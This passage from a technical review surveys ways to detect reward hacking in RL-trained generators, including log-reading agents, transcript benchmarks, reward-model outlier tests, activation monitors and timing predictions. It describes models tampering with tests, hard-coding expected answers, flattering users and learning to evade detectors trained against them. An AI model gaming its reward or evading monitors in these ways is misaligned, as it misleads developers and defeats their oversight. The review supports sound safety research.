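| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrase | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |

Within each task, the generator found the features with higher odds ratios sooner. A possible reason is that GRPO reinforces everything in a successful response, including incidental features. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83. Six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

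The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. A phrase that appears in 1% of responses can have the same odds ratio as one that appears in 40%, but GRPO has far fewer chances to reinforce the rarer one. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two of their runs never hacked.

If the pattern holds, the earliest shortcuts are features that good responses already contain, such as a friendly closing in a medical answer. These are hard for a reviewer to judge because the first responses that use them will often be good answers.

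How readily a model exploits a rewarded feature seems to depend on how hard the feature is to write. In the 100 steps after onset, the shortcut spread rapidly in every run except the one with the planted format. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature, it produced the favoured words in 100% of 300 attempts, the closing phrase in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. Raising the bonus didn't speed up the format's spread much, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. However, the shortcut spread slowly in only one run, so the explanation rests on a single case.

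If a closing phrase takes over within 100 steps of onset, a monitor that checks every 100 steps could miss the whole early phase. The format changes slowly enough for the monitor to check it many times, but the change from one check to the next might be too small to notice.

### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent to find when reward hacking begins without knowing the planted feature. The agent is a language model with tools for reading logs, calculating statistics, running Python programs and keeping track of its hypotheses. The logs record the step, prompt, response, overall training reward and rubric, but not the clean score or which responses earned the bonus.

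In successful searches, the agent works roughly like this:

1. Read responses from the beginning, middle and end of the run, and look for habits that have become more common.
2. Pick a suspect, such as a closing phrase, and count how often it appears at several steps.
3. Find two steps between which the count rises sharply.
4. Check more steps inside that interval until the start of the rise is clear.
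5. Report a date with evidence from before, during and after the change, or report nothing if no suspect survives.

The fourth step is efficient once the agent knows what to count. If the counts are clear, halving the interval seven times narrows a run of 631 training steps to about five. Fifty responses per training step are often enough, giving a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a share of 10% and about 7 for a share of 40%.

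Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, running on several models. They also tested a simple monitor, which used Qwen3.5-plus to judge three responses and their written reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the sum of each detector's errors over the six hacked runs. The simple monitors missed three runs each, so their totals cover only the other three.

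| Detector | Steps from the onset, total | Steps outside the range, total | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
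| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 | $0.003 |

The best version was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it dated the slow format run to step 383 instead of 301. On the other five runs, its average error was under 8 steps. Claude Code, using the same model, did worse overall, which suggests that the search procedure helped. But Claude Code dated the format run more accurately, at step 341, and two thirds of the rest of its error came from a single run.

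The simple monitor makes 16 checks, which are about 42 steps apart in a 631-step run, so it can't date the onset precisely. It also judges each check without seeing the others, and a friendly closing looks normal in isolation. It missed all three HealthBench runs, and adding the scores didn't help. Repeated trials on the same run gave very different dates, with a typical standard deviation of about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the detection agent.

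The agent was better at identifying when the hacks appeared than at naming them. With Qwen3.5-plus, its label fit the planted feature in four of the six runs. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it labelled the hack "length inflation", although it correctly cited "feel free" as evidence. In another run, it described the closing phrases as padding with comments about the answer. Claude Code with Sonnet dated the hacks less accurately, but all six of its labels reasonably described the planted features. Anyone repairing the judge needs the right description more than the exact step, so it's worth reading the agent's evidence as well as its label.

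The agent's dates were later than the official onset in four of the six runs. Developers who use such a date to choose a checkpoint should therefore go back further than the date itself. In the format run, for example, returning to step 383 would keep 82 steps of training in which the shortcut had already started to spread.

These tests leave out some difficulties of ordinary training. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often a method raises a false alarm. Each run had only one planted bias, and most of the features showed up as words or layouts that a program could count. In the rubric experiments with a panel of stronger judges, many mistakes came from answers that met only part of a requirement. Such answers may contain no phrase to count, and Wang and colleagues accept that subtler hacks may need human review or a better judge.

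The agent also had the benefit of hindsight, since it normally reads the log after training and can compare the first responses with the last. One early version, built on another model, did little more than make this comparison, and it dated a hack to the final step, 631, although the hack began at step 116. During live training, the latest responses may contain only a faint version of the shortcut. The published dates therefore don't show how many steps would pass before the agent raised an alarm.

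### Judging one transcript or several

The simple monitor's failures suggest that a language model needs something to compare a response with. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this more directly on programming. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of a programming agent at work, averaging 26 messages each, and 249 of them are benign. The hacks include changing the tests, writing the expected answers into the code and extending a time limit instead of making the program faster.

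Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, following instructions to make the hacks subtle and realistic. It also wrote benign transcripts that take some thought to recognise as benign. Three software engineers reviewed them, and about 81% passed.

Deshpande and colleagues tested whether language models could detect reward hacks in single transcripts and in groups of five or ten. Their best result was for GPT-5.2, which scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. They describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for hacked and benign transcripts and is harder to interpret than a share.

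If the single-transcript test used the whole collection, guessing by coin toss would give a macro F1 of about 50%, so GPT-5.2's 45% was worse than chance. A model could score 45% by catching 12% of the hacks and never flagging a benign transcript. Other mixtures of errors could give the same score, and macro F1 can't distinguish them.

Models may detect hacks better in groups because the group includes examples of ordinary behaviour. Consistent with this, they did better when more of the group was benign. They did worse on hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than on hacks visible in the code's form, while people did well on both.

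Deshpande and colleagues modelled their groups on GRPO's, but the members of each group appear to come from different tasks, and differences between tasks could interfere with the model's judgments. Comparing answers to the same prompt might work better, though this benchmark doesn't test that.

The makeup of the group of answers matters as much as its size. Early in hacking, most answers to a prompt are still ordinary, so a hacked one stands out. Once the shortcut is widespread, all ten answers may end with the same phrase, and none looks unusual. Adding answers from the base model keeps the comparison useful at both stages. A reviewer could read five current answers and five base answers to each probe prompt, mixed together, and pick out those that seem written to score well with the grader rather than to help the user.

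The benchmark's main weakness is that a model wrote its hacks on request. Hacks learned through training may be stranger or less deliberate, so a judge's score on these transcripts gives only a rough idea of how well it would do on a real training run.

### Distances inside the reward model

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. Two responses with the same score can have very different lists, so someone who can see inside the reward model can compare responses by more than their scores. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use these numbers to look for responses unlike anything the base model writes.

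Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each response into a short list of typically 128 or 256 numbers, called its latent representation, and calculates the score from that list alone. For each number, the model produces a mean and a spread, then draws a random value from the resulting bell curve. Training maximises

log P(preferred response beats the other) − β × KL(bell curves for the response ‖ standard bell curves)

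with the KL term added up over both responses in the pair. The second part penalises the model for making a response's bell curves differ from the standard ones, which have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If every response had the standard curves, the list would carry no information. The model therefore pays for each piece of information it keeps, and should keep mainly what helps to predict preferences. Here β sets the price.

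The reference set consists of responses from the base model, which in this work is a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Let μ be the average of their representations and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a new response with representation s, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

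Unlike ordinary distance, it accounts for how much variation is normal in each direction. Suppose a representation has two unrelated numbers, and the base model's responses have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A response that differs from the average by 1 on only the first number is at a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. If it differs by 1 on only the second number, the distance is 10. A hacked response can therefore be an outlier without being extreme in every way. It may have a combination of features, such as excessive caution on a harmless question, that the base model almost never produces.

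If the reference representations follow a multivariate bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the list, which gives a p-value for each response. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a p-value below 0.01 and call the flagged share the Mahalanobis outlier probability. In the example with two numbers, the cut-off is a distance of 3.0. With 128 numbers, the cut-off is 13.0, and a typical base response has a distance of about 11.3.

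### What the outliers contain

Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and examined their responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. The hacked responses were consistently much further from the base model's responses than the normal ones were. In runs with an ordinary reward model, the share of responses that were outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

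They show this separation in plots, without a table of missed hacks and false alarms. GPT-4's labels also cover only three kinds of failure, all fairly blatant. A confident answer with a false statement might stay well inside the normal range, and these labels wouldn't reveal the miss.

The method depends on InfoRM's representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably match the hacked responses. Even in InfoRM, neither ordinary distance nor the angle between representations separated hacked responses from the rest. Developers who already have a reward model would therefore need to train an InfoRM model as well, even if they used it only for monitoring. This works in principle, since Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to examine generators trained on other reward models.

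The true false-alarm rate can be higher than the formula's 1%, because the covariance matrix has to be estimated from the reference set. For 128 numbers, that matrix has 8,256 separate entries. Even if the representations follow a perfect bell curve, the formula would flag about 14% of new base responses with a reference set of 1,000 responses, and about 1.4% with 10,000. Miao and colleagues also remove extreme responses from the reference set to make it more like a bell curve, which shrinks the remaining spread and makes ordinary responses look more extreme.

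Developers can correct for this by generating new base responses that are not in the reference set and measuring how many the test flags. If it flags 14% of those and 16% of the current generator's responses, little has changed. As with scores, developers should use the same prompts for both groups and report each type of prompt separately. Miao and colleagues found more hacking on prompts designed to test harmlessness than on ordinary requests for help.

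A large distance shows only that a response is unusual, and an excellent answer could be unusual too. The test also detects only responses that are far from the average representation. If training made a generator give nearly the same bland answer every time, and that answer sat close to the average, the outlier share would fall towards zero. Separately measuring how varied the responses are would catch this.

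### Stopping a run when outliers appear

Miao and colleagues tried using the outlier share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B early with an ordinary reward model. They had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with the base model's. On both sets of prompts tested, the generator that stopped early did substantially better than the one that trained to the end. It also did better than a generator trained with a KL penalty.

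This is useful evidence because the signal changed the outcome of a real run. But the ordinary run got much worse later, so almost any rule that stopped training before the decline would have helped. A comparison with stopping at a fixed step would show how much the outlier share adds.

The outlier share also helped in choosing settings. It rose late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when β was 0.1 or above. GPT-4's comparisons also favoured a β of 0.1.

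In other runs, Miao and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the training objective as a penalty. The outlier share then stayed low, but this is weak evidence that hacking has stopped, because the penalty directly rewards a low share. Their GPT-4 comparisons, which favoured the generators trained with the penalty, are better evidence. As with ArtifactReward for images, developers who train on a detector's score need a different detector to check the result.

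### Signals inside the generator

With the generator's own weights, an observer can look at how it produced a response as well as at the words. One technique is to make a gradient fingerprint. For a prompt x and a response y, it starts from

g(x, y) = gradient of log P(y | x) with respect to the generator's weights

A response's gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. Two responses with different words may require similar changes if they rely on the same trick.

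The gradient for each response has one entry per weight, or billions of numbers. Multiplying it by a fixed random matrix reduces it to a fingerprint of, say, 1,000 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between gradients. A clustering program then groups similar fingerprints, and people read a few responses from each cluster to decide what it contains.

Suppose 500 responses form four clusters, and a reviewer reads ten from each. In one cluster of 60, nine of the ten are padded with irrelevant detail. The reviewer can then flag the other 50 as possibly padded without reading them. But with only ten labels, the true share of padded responses in that cluster could plausibly be as low as 55%, so each flagged response still needs checking.

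The clusters may also separate responses by topic or length instead of by reward hacking. For example, medical answers could form one group and recipes another. Comparing fingerprints only among responses to the same prompt removes the effect of topic, but it requires many responses per prompt. Each fingerprint also needs a backward pass through the generator, which takes more compute than scoring the response.

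Activation monitors are cheaper to run once they exist. Activations are the numbers that the generator's layers pass on as it writes each word. To build a monitor, developers collect activations from a benign model and from one that they have deliberately trained to hack. They then fit a classifier, which can be as simple as

P(hacking) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned. The classifier can give a score at every word, so it could raise an alarm before the response is finished.

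The classifier may learn to tell the two models apart instead of recognising hacking. If the hacking model trained mostly on programming tasks, the classifier could identify it from traces of that training, even when it gives an honest answer. A fair test should include honest answers from the hacking model and hacks of a kind that neither model saw during training. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so a monitor built at step 0 may become less accurate by step 500.

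### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Reviewers can look for signs of cheating in the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, but a generator may take a shortcut and still write a respectable solution. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026), by Xinpeng Wang, Nitish Joshi and others, addresses this by measuring how much of the reasoning the generator needs before it can earn the reward.

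The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the generator answer immediately, and scores each answer. Repeating this a few times at each point gives an average reward. The rewards in this table are invented.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

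Both responses earn the same final reward, but most of the reasoning in the second made no difference to the result. The area under each curve summarizes this difference. It is 0.45 for the honest solution and 0.78 for the shortcut when the points are joined with straight lines.

An easy question also produces a large area, because the generator can answer it with little reasoning. The area can be compared with the base model's on the same prompt. If the base model needs most of its reasoning and the fine-tuned generator needs only a quarter, the generator has either become much better at the problem or found a way to earn the reward without solving it. A person can then remove a likely clue, such as an answer left in the prompt, and check whether the answer still earns the reward.

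The test suits tasks with short answers that a program can check. Cutting off the plan for an essay and demanding the essay at once would change its quality for many reasons. The test would also be poor at detecting a friendly closing phrase, which needs no reasoning. Wang and colleagues place this work among methods for tasks with verifiable answers, so they built a different kind of detector for open-ended tasks.

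### Choosing by what is available

The methods ask for quite different things, and a developer may have only some of them.

| Method | Labelled hacks | Trusted comparison | Access | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reading logs | None | Early steps of the same run | Saved responses and scores | Many, from many steps |
| Judging in groups | None | Benign responses in the group | Saved responses | Several per group |
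| Mahalanobis distance | None to run it, some to test it | Base model's responses | Weights of an InfoRM reward model | Thousands from the base model |
| Gradient fingerprints | A few per cluster | Helpful but not essential | Generator's weights | Many, preferably for each prompt |
| Activation monitor | Examples from a hacking model | Examples from a benign model | Generator's activations | One, once the monitor is trained |
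| Truncated reasoning | None | Base model on the same prompts | Ability to restart the generator midway, and the reward | Several per cut-off point |

An outside reviewer who receives only logs can use the first two methods. The logs should include responses from throughout the run, because a reviewer who sees only the final checkpoint can't tell whether a habit is new. Developers who control the training can use any of the methods, but they may have no examples of the hack they will encounter, so methods that compare against the base model suit them better than methods that learn from known hacks.

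There is less evidence from live training. Miao and colleagues tracked the outlier share during training and used it to stop a run. Wang and colleagues ran their agent alongside training without slowing it down, but scored the agent on how accurately it identified in retrospect when hacking began. Deshpande and colleagues used only finished transcripts that did not come from a training run. Developers can include gradient fingerprints, activation monitors and truncated reasoning in a regular check on probe prompts. A developer who wants to rely on one of these methods should first test it on an old run, giving it only the responses available at each step, and note when it would have flagged hacking.

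## Testing a detector and acting on an alarm

Replaying one old run can show that a detector is able to catch reward hacking, but not how often it will. To estimate that, developers need several runs with reward hacking and several without it.

### Dated runs and healthy runs

For each run that went wrong, at least two people should review the outputs to estimate when the reward hacking began. They should see the outputs in shuffled order, without the step numbers, the scores or the detector's results. If their estimates differ, developers can keep the range and measure the detector against both the earliest and the latest estimate.

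The date of onset depends on how it is defined. In the planted-bias runs of Wang and colleagues, onset could come when as few as 16% of responses earned the bonus. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. An alarm between those two points is late by the first definition and early by the second, so delays from different papers may not be comparable.

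A detector should also be tested on healthy runs, because one that raised an alarm in every run would never miss a hack. For text, developers can create healthy runs by closing a known loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with and without a flaw that let it replace the tests, and repeated each set-up ten times. The generator still improves without the flaw, so a detector tested on both kinds of run has to tell hacking from learning. An image reward model has no single flaw to close, so the healthy runs would have to be ones in which people judged that the images improved throughout.

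Three results are worth recording:

- A miss is a hacked run in which the detector never raises an alarm.
- A false alarm is an alarm in a healthy run, or before the onset in a hacked one.
- The delay is the number of training steps from the onset to the first alarm after it.

Detection delay is misleading without the detection rate and the false alarm rate. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about teams of learning agents, includes a test in which only one run in three triggered a detection, and that came long after the change. More sensitive settings detected changes earlier but raised many more false alarms before the change.

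An average delay also leaves out runs the detector misses. Suppose one detector flags five of ten hacked runs after 10 steps and misses the rest, while another flags all ten after 40 steps. The first has the shorter average delay, but within 50 steps it catches only half as many runs as the second. The share of runs caught within a fixed number of steps is a better summary.

A small test gives little information about a detector's false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarms in ten healthy runs, its false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 healthy runs without an alarm.

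### How many alarms are true

GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of the samples that Ba and colleagues tested. Suppose a judge is right 90.5% of the time on both hacked and healthy checks, and 5% of checks are hacked. Out of 1,000 checks, the judge would flag about 45 of the 50 hacked ones and 90 of the 950 healthy ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be true.

In general, if p is the share of checks that are hacked, s the share of hacked checks that the judge flags and f the share of healthy checks that it flags,

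share of alarms that are true = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When hacking is rare, the judge's false-alarm rate (f) affects the share of alarms that are true much more than its detection rate (s) does. Halving f would raise that share from 33% to 50%, but halving the miss rate (1 − s) would raise it only to about 35%.

A second judge can confirm alarms or look for hacks that the first one missed. The table assumes that the two judges are equally accurate and make independent errors.

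| Rule for raising an alarm | Hacked checks flagged, out of 50 | Healthy checks flagged, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 45 | 90 | 33% |
| Both judges must agree | 41 | 9 | 83% |
| Either judge is enough | 50 | 172 | 22% |

Requiring both judges to agree adds little work, because the second judge has to evaluate only the 135 or so checks that the first one flagged. But it nearly doubles the number of missed hacks, from 5 to 9.

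The benefit shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 45 healthy checks remain flagged, and 48% of alarms are true instead of 83%.

Language models seem to share weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained a generator with one language model as the judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The added errors were probably missed hacks more often than false alarms, but they show that a different language model isn't necessarily an independent check. A held-out reward or a person is more likely to make different mistakes.

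### Detectors on unfamiliar hacks

A detector can also do well on the hacks its developers know and poorly on others. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RH-Detect* by combining eleven public text datasets and sorting the hacks into six categories: gaming an evaluator's taste in style, flattery, gaming a test, interfering with the test environment, tampering with the reward, and deception.

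Six language models scored 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest pooled AUROC, 0.962. Its average AUROC over the six datasets was 0.943, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 0.951. The order changes because pooling compares hacked transcripts from one dataset with clean ones from another, which mixes differences between datasets with differences between hacked and clean transcripts. Averaging rewards over different prompts causes a similar problem.

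Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The four strongest of the models tested on all six were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The transcripts also differ from the other datasets in length, subject and labelling, so Quan and colleagues don't claim that tool use causes the gap. The gap isn't visible in the pooled score.

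About half of the transcripts were hacked, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in a training run. The published figures imply that Gemini caught about 89% of hacks and flagged 2.2% of clean transcripts. If only 5% of transcripts were hacked, about 68% of its alarms would be correct. GPT-5 Nano caught about 85% of hacks but flagged 35% of clean transcripts, so at the same 5% rate only about one in nine of its alarms would be correct.

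The format of the transcript also affects the results. Removing the written reasoning raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set. Developers should therefore test the exact combination of model, instructions and format they plan to use.

Quan and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B as a detector on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth.

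| Dataset left out of training | What it contains | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Arithmetic puzzles with an editable test | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | Programming and literary questions | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | Calculations with a readable answer file | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | Agents on software and research tasks | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | Programming agents | 0.716 | 0.742 |
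| School of Reward Hacks | Short tasks with an exploitable measure | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training helped on five datasets but made results much worse on the sixth. On multiple-choice questions, the detector trained on ordinary transcripts scored 0.445, worse than guessing. When all six datasets appeared in both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.997. The two tests aren't identical, but the gap suggests how much a random split can inflate a detector's score.

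The old alarm threshold didn't always work, even where the ranking improved. On TRACE, training raised the detector's AUROC slightly, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 57.6% to 56.7%, and its wrong predictions became much more confident.

All of this evidence comes from text, but it is a reason to distrust an image detector validated on one reward model. A detector developed on images damaged by HPS may have learned to spot over-saturated colours and may miss the blur associated with CLIP. With damaged images from four reward models, developers could build the detector on three and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each model has been held out and reporting all four results separately. They should also hold out kinds of damage. HPS and HP both over-saturate colours, so if only HPS were left out, the detector could still learn about over-saturation from HP.

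Testing on saved outputs also can't show how well a detector will work once training depends on it. Wong and colleagues compared judges that were similarly accurate before training. The generator solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, but 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. They also simulated detectors that made purely random errors. Even at 70% accuracy, these worked as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors give the generator no pattern to learn, so developers should look at what a detector's mistakes have in common as well as how many it makes.

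### Predicting when hacks will take over

Checking every step would take a lot of resources and produce many false alarms, so it helps to know when hacking is likely. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict, before a training run starts, the step at which half of the answers are hacks, written t₅₀. Careful judges could usually notice hacks some time before this step.

The same settings can give very different dates in repeated runs, so SimHack predicts a distribution of t₅₀. It works like this:

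1. Sample answers from the untrained generator and estimate, for each prompt, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else.
2. Take the prompts in the planned order and draw simulated answers from those probabilities.
3. Compare each answer's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and adjust the probabilities for every prompt.
4. Repeat until the end of the planned run, then simulate the whole run again many times.

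SimHack estimates the size of the adjustments in step 3 from real reference runs. In the main test, Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the results of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model, then compared the predictions with ten real runs of each set-up.

SimHack's predicted median of t₅₀ was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between the predicted and real medians was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up as the prediction gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One set-up, with a low learning rate, had zero error by both methods, probably because hacks never reached half of the answers and t₅₀ was set to the final step in every run. Excluding that set-up, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

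Deng and colleagues found cases in which a generator that hacked more at the start reached t₅₀ later than one that hacked less. The order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate all changed t₅₀, even with the same starting model.

GRPO's formula helps explain this. Suppose one of 16 answers to a prompt is a hack that earns the full reward. If the other 15 fail, the hack's advantage is 3.9. If eight of the others are correct and earn the same reward, its advantage is 0.9. The hack is equally common in both groups, but training reinforces it more than four times as strongly when correct answers are rare.

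The number of answers sampled per prompt matters because training can't reinforce a hack that never appears. If a hack has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once is 1.6% with 16 answers and 6.2% with 64. Deng and colleagues found that hacks took over sooner with more answers per prompt.

### Which prompts to watch, and how often

SimHack also estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one prompt raises the probability of hacks on others. For the prompt with the strongest effect, the example hack was a program that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

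In one set of tasks, many early answers passed the visible examples with a faulty method and few simply stored the expected outputs, but storing outputs eventually became the main failure. Developers could therefore add the prompts with the strongest effects to their probe prompts, while keeping others in case a different hack appears. Deng and colleagues don't describe a run without the high-ranked prompts, so it isn't clear how much hacking those prompts cause.

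The early end of the t₅₀ distribution is more useful than the median for timing checks. Suppose the 20th percentile is step 150, meaning hacks take over after that step in 80% of simulated runs. Deng and colleagues' errors on this percentile amount to predicting it about 10% too late on average, and about 20% too late for the worst set-up. Allowing for a 20% error moves the estimate to the earlier step 125. If hacks need about 60 steps to grow from a visible minority to half of the answers, people might first notice them around step 65. Developers could then check every 20 steps from step 40 to step 220.

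Those ten checks would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of healthy runs if they relied on the judge from the earlier example alone. Requiring a second, independent judge to agree would lower this to 9%. Confirmation is more important when checks are more frequent, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

The predictions require extra compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. In the main set of tasks, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers from the untrained generator for each of 992 prompts. The 133 GPU-hours don't include this sampling, which produced about as many answers as 20 ordinary training runs of the larger model would, but without updating the weights.

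SimHack also needs a known loophole, reference runs on the same pool of prompts, and a label for every answer. Its tests cover only programming, so its accuracy for image generators is unknown. Developers without a simulator can use past runs with the same settings. If they have five, the next run has a one in six chance of going wrong earlier than all of them.

### Choosing a response

The certainty developers need before acting on an alarm depends on the action. A false alarm wastes little time if they only pause the run to look at some images. It does more harm if they permanently remove a reward, and if only a third of alarms are true, two out of three removals would be unnecessary.

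| Response | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep an earlier checkpoint | An approximate onset | Gives up any improvement still to come |
| Roll back and continue | An approximate onset and a change to the training | The hack may return |
| Drop a reward | Several rewards and evidence of which is at fault | Training no longer includes what that reward measured |
| Drop or penalise flagged outputs | A detector that can check every output | The detector becomes part of training |
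| Restrain suspect outputs | Other reward models for comparison | Those models are no longer fully held out |

Stopping training is the simplest choice and has some support from the EvalStop simulations and the runs that stopped when outliers appeared. It makes most sense when the best checkpoint is already good enough to use.

Rolling back restores the generator but leaves the flaw in the reward, so developers should change something before they resume training. Easier prompts may help. When Wong and colleagues switched from a training set on which the generator initially solved 20% of problems to one on which it solved 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average across their set-ups.

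Putting easy prompts first may not help. Deng and colleagues found that hacks took over earlier with that order than with many others, possibly because it leaves the hard prompts, where correct answers are rare, until the end. In real runs, hacks took over 96.6% later on average with four orders the team chose using SimHack than with four standard orders.

Dropping a reward, as Ba and colleagues' agent did with HPS and CLIP, works only if the remaining rewards still cover what the developers want. A wrong diagnosis also does more harm with this response than with any other, because dropping the wrong reward means training continues on the faulty one without the reward that might have counteracted it.

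Developers can instead act on individual outputs. Wong and colleagues compared dropping flagged answers from training with subtracting a penalty from their reward. Light, infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking. Heavier ones did, but 40% of runs with the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the detector's score, ended with almost no correct answers. Dropping answers worked no better than penalties when the detector was a language model, but they recommend dropping answers when the detector reads the generator's activations. Training against a detector can teach the generator to evade it, so at least one detector should stay out of training.

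Losing one good answer out of 16 to a false alarm changes an update only slightly, so Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold, which catches more hacks but raises more false alarms. The same threshold would be a poor choice for deciding when to stop a run.

Together, a lower threshold, easier prompts and a stronger judge reduced flattery in medical answers to the level of a generator trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In short biographies, a similar combination stopped the generator from inventing facts to seem more detailed. Still, no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance, although the medical result comes close.

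### Restraining only the suspect images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to images whose training reward looks suspiciously high. It measures suspicion by comparing ranks:

suspicion = share of other images beaten on the training reward − average share beaten on the other reward models

The other reward models are Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the others on the training reward, but only 30% on Aesthetic Score and 40% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.35, which gives 0.60. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% of the others on the same three models scores only 0.10. Using ranks makes the reward models comparable even though their scales differ.

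At first, the penalty applies to the most suspicious 10% of images for each prompt. This share grows by a tenth when average suspicion rises above its recent range and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below. The penalty measures distance from a reference model, which GARDO replaces with a copy of the current generator at least every 100 steps. GARDO also gives good images a larger advantage if they differ from the others for the same prompt.

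He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium for 2,000 steps using GenEval scores as the reward. The table leaves out Aesthetic Score and ImageReward because they help determine which images GARDO restrains. HPSv3 is a newer version of HPS.

| Training | GenEval (training reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
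| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the training reward of the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but PickScore and HPSv3 both ended slightly below the base model's scores. Without the diversity bonus, HPSv3 was 8.61, so the selective penalty and the resets don't account for all of GARDO's benefit.

The generator with a penalty on every image has better held-out scores, but it also made less progress on GenEval. A comparison at similar training rewards would be more informative, and the results with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, are closer to that. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17, while the ordinary penalty reached 0.90 after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. These results are better evidence for GARDO, although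 diversity fell well below the base model's under both methods.

The benefit can still shrink with more training. When the reward was for rendering text correctly, GARDO's HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, while the training reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96. He et al. report no human ratings. They also don't compare selecting images by suspicion score with selecting a random 10%, so it is unclear how much the suspicion score contributes.

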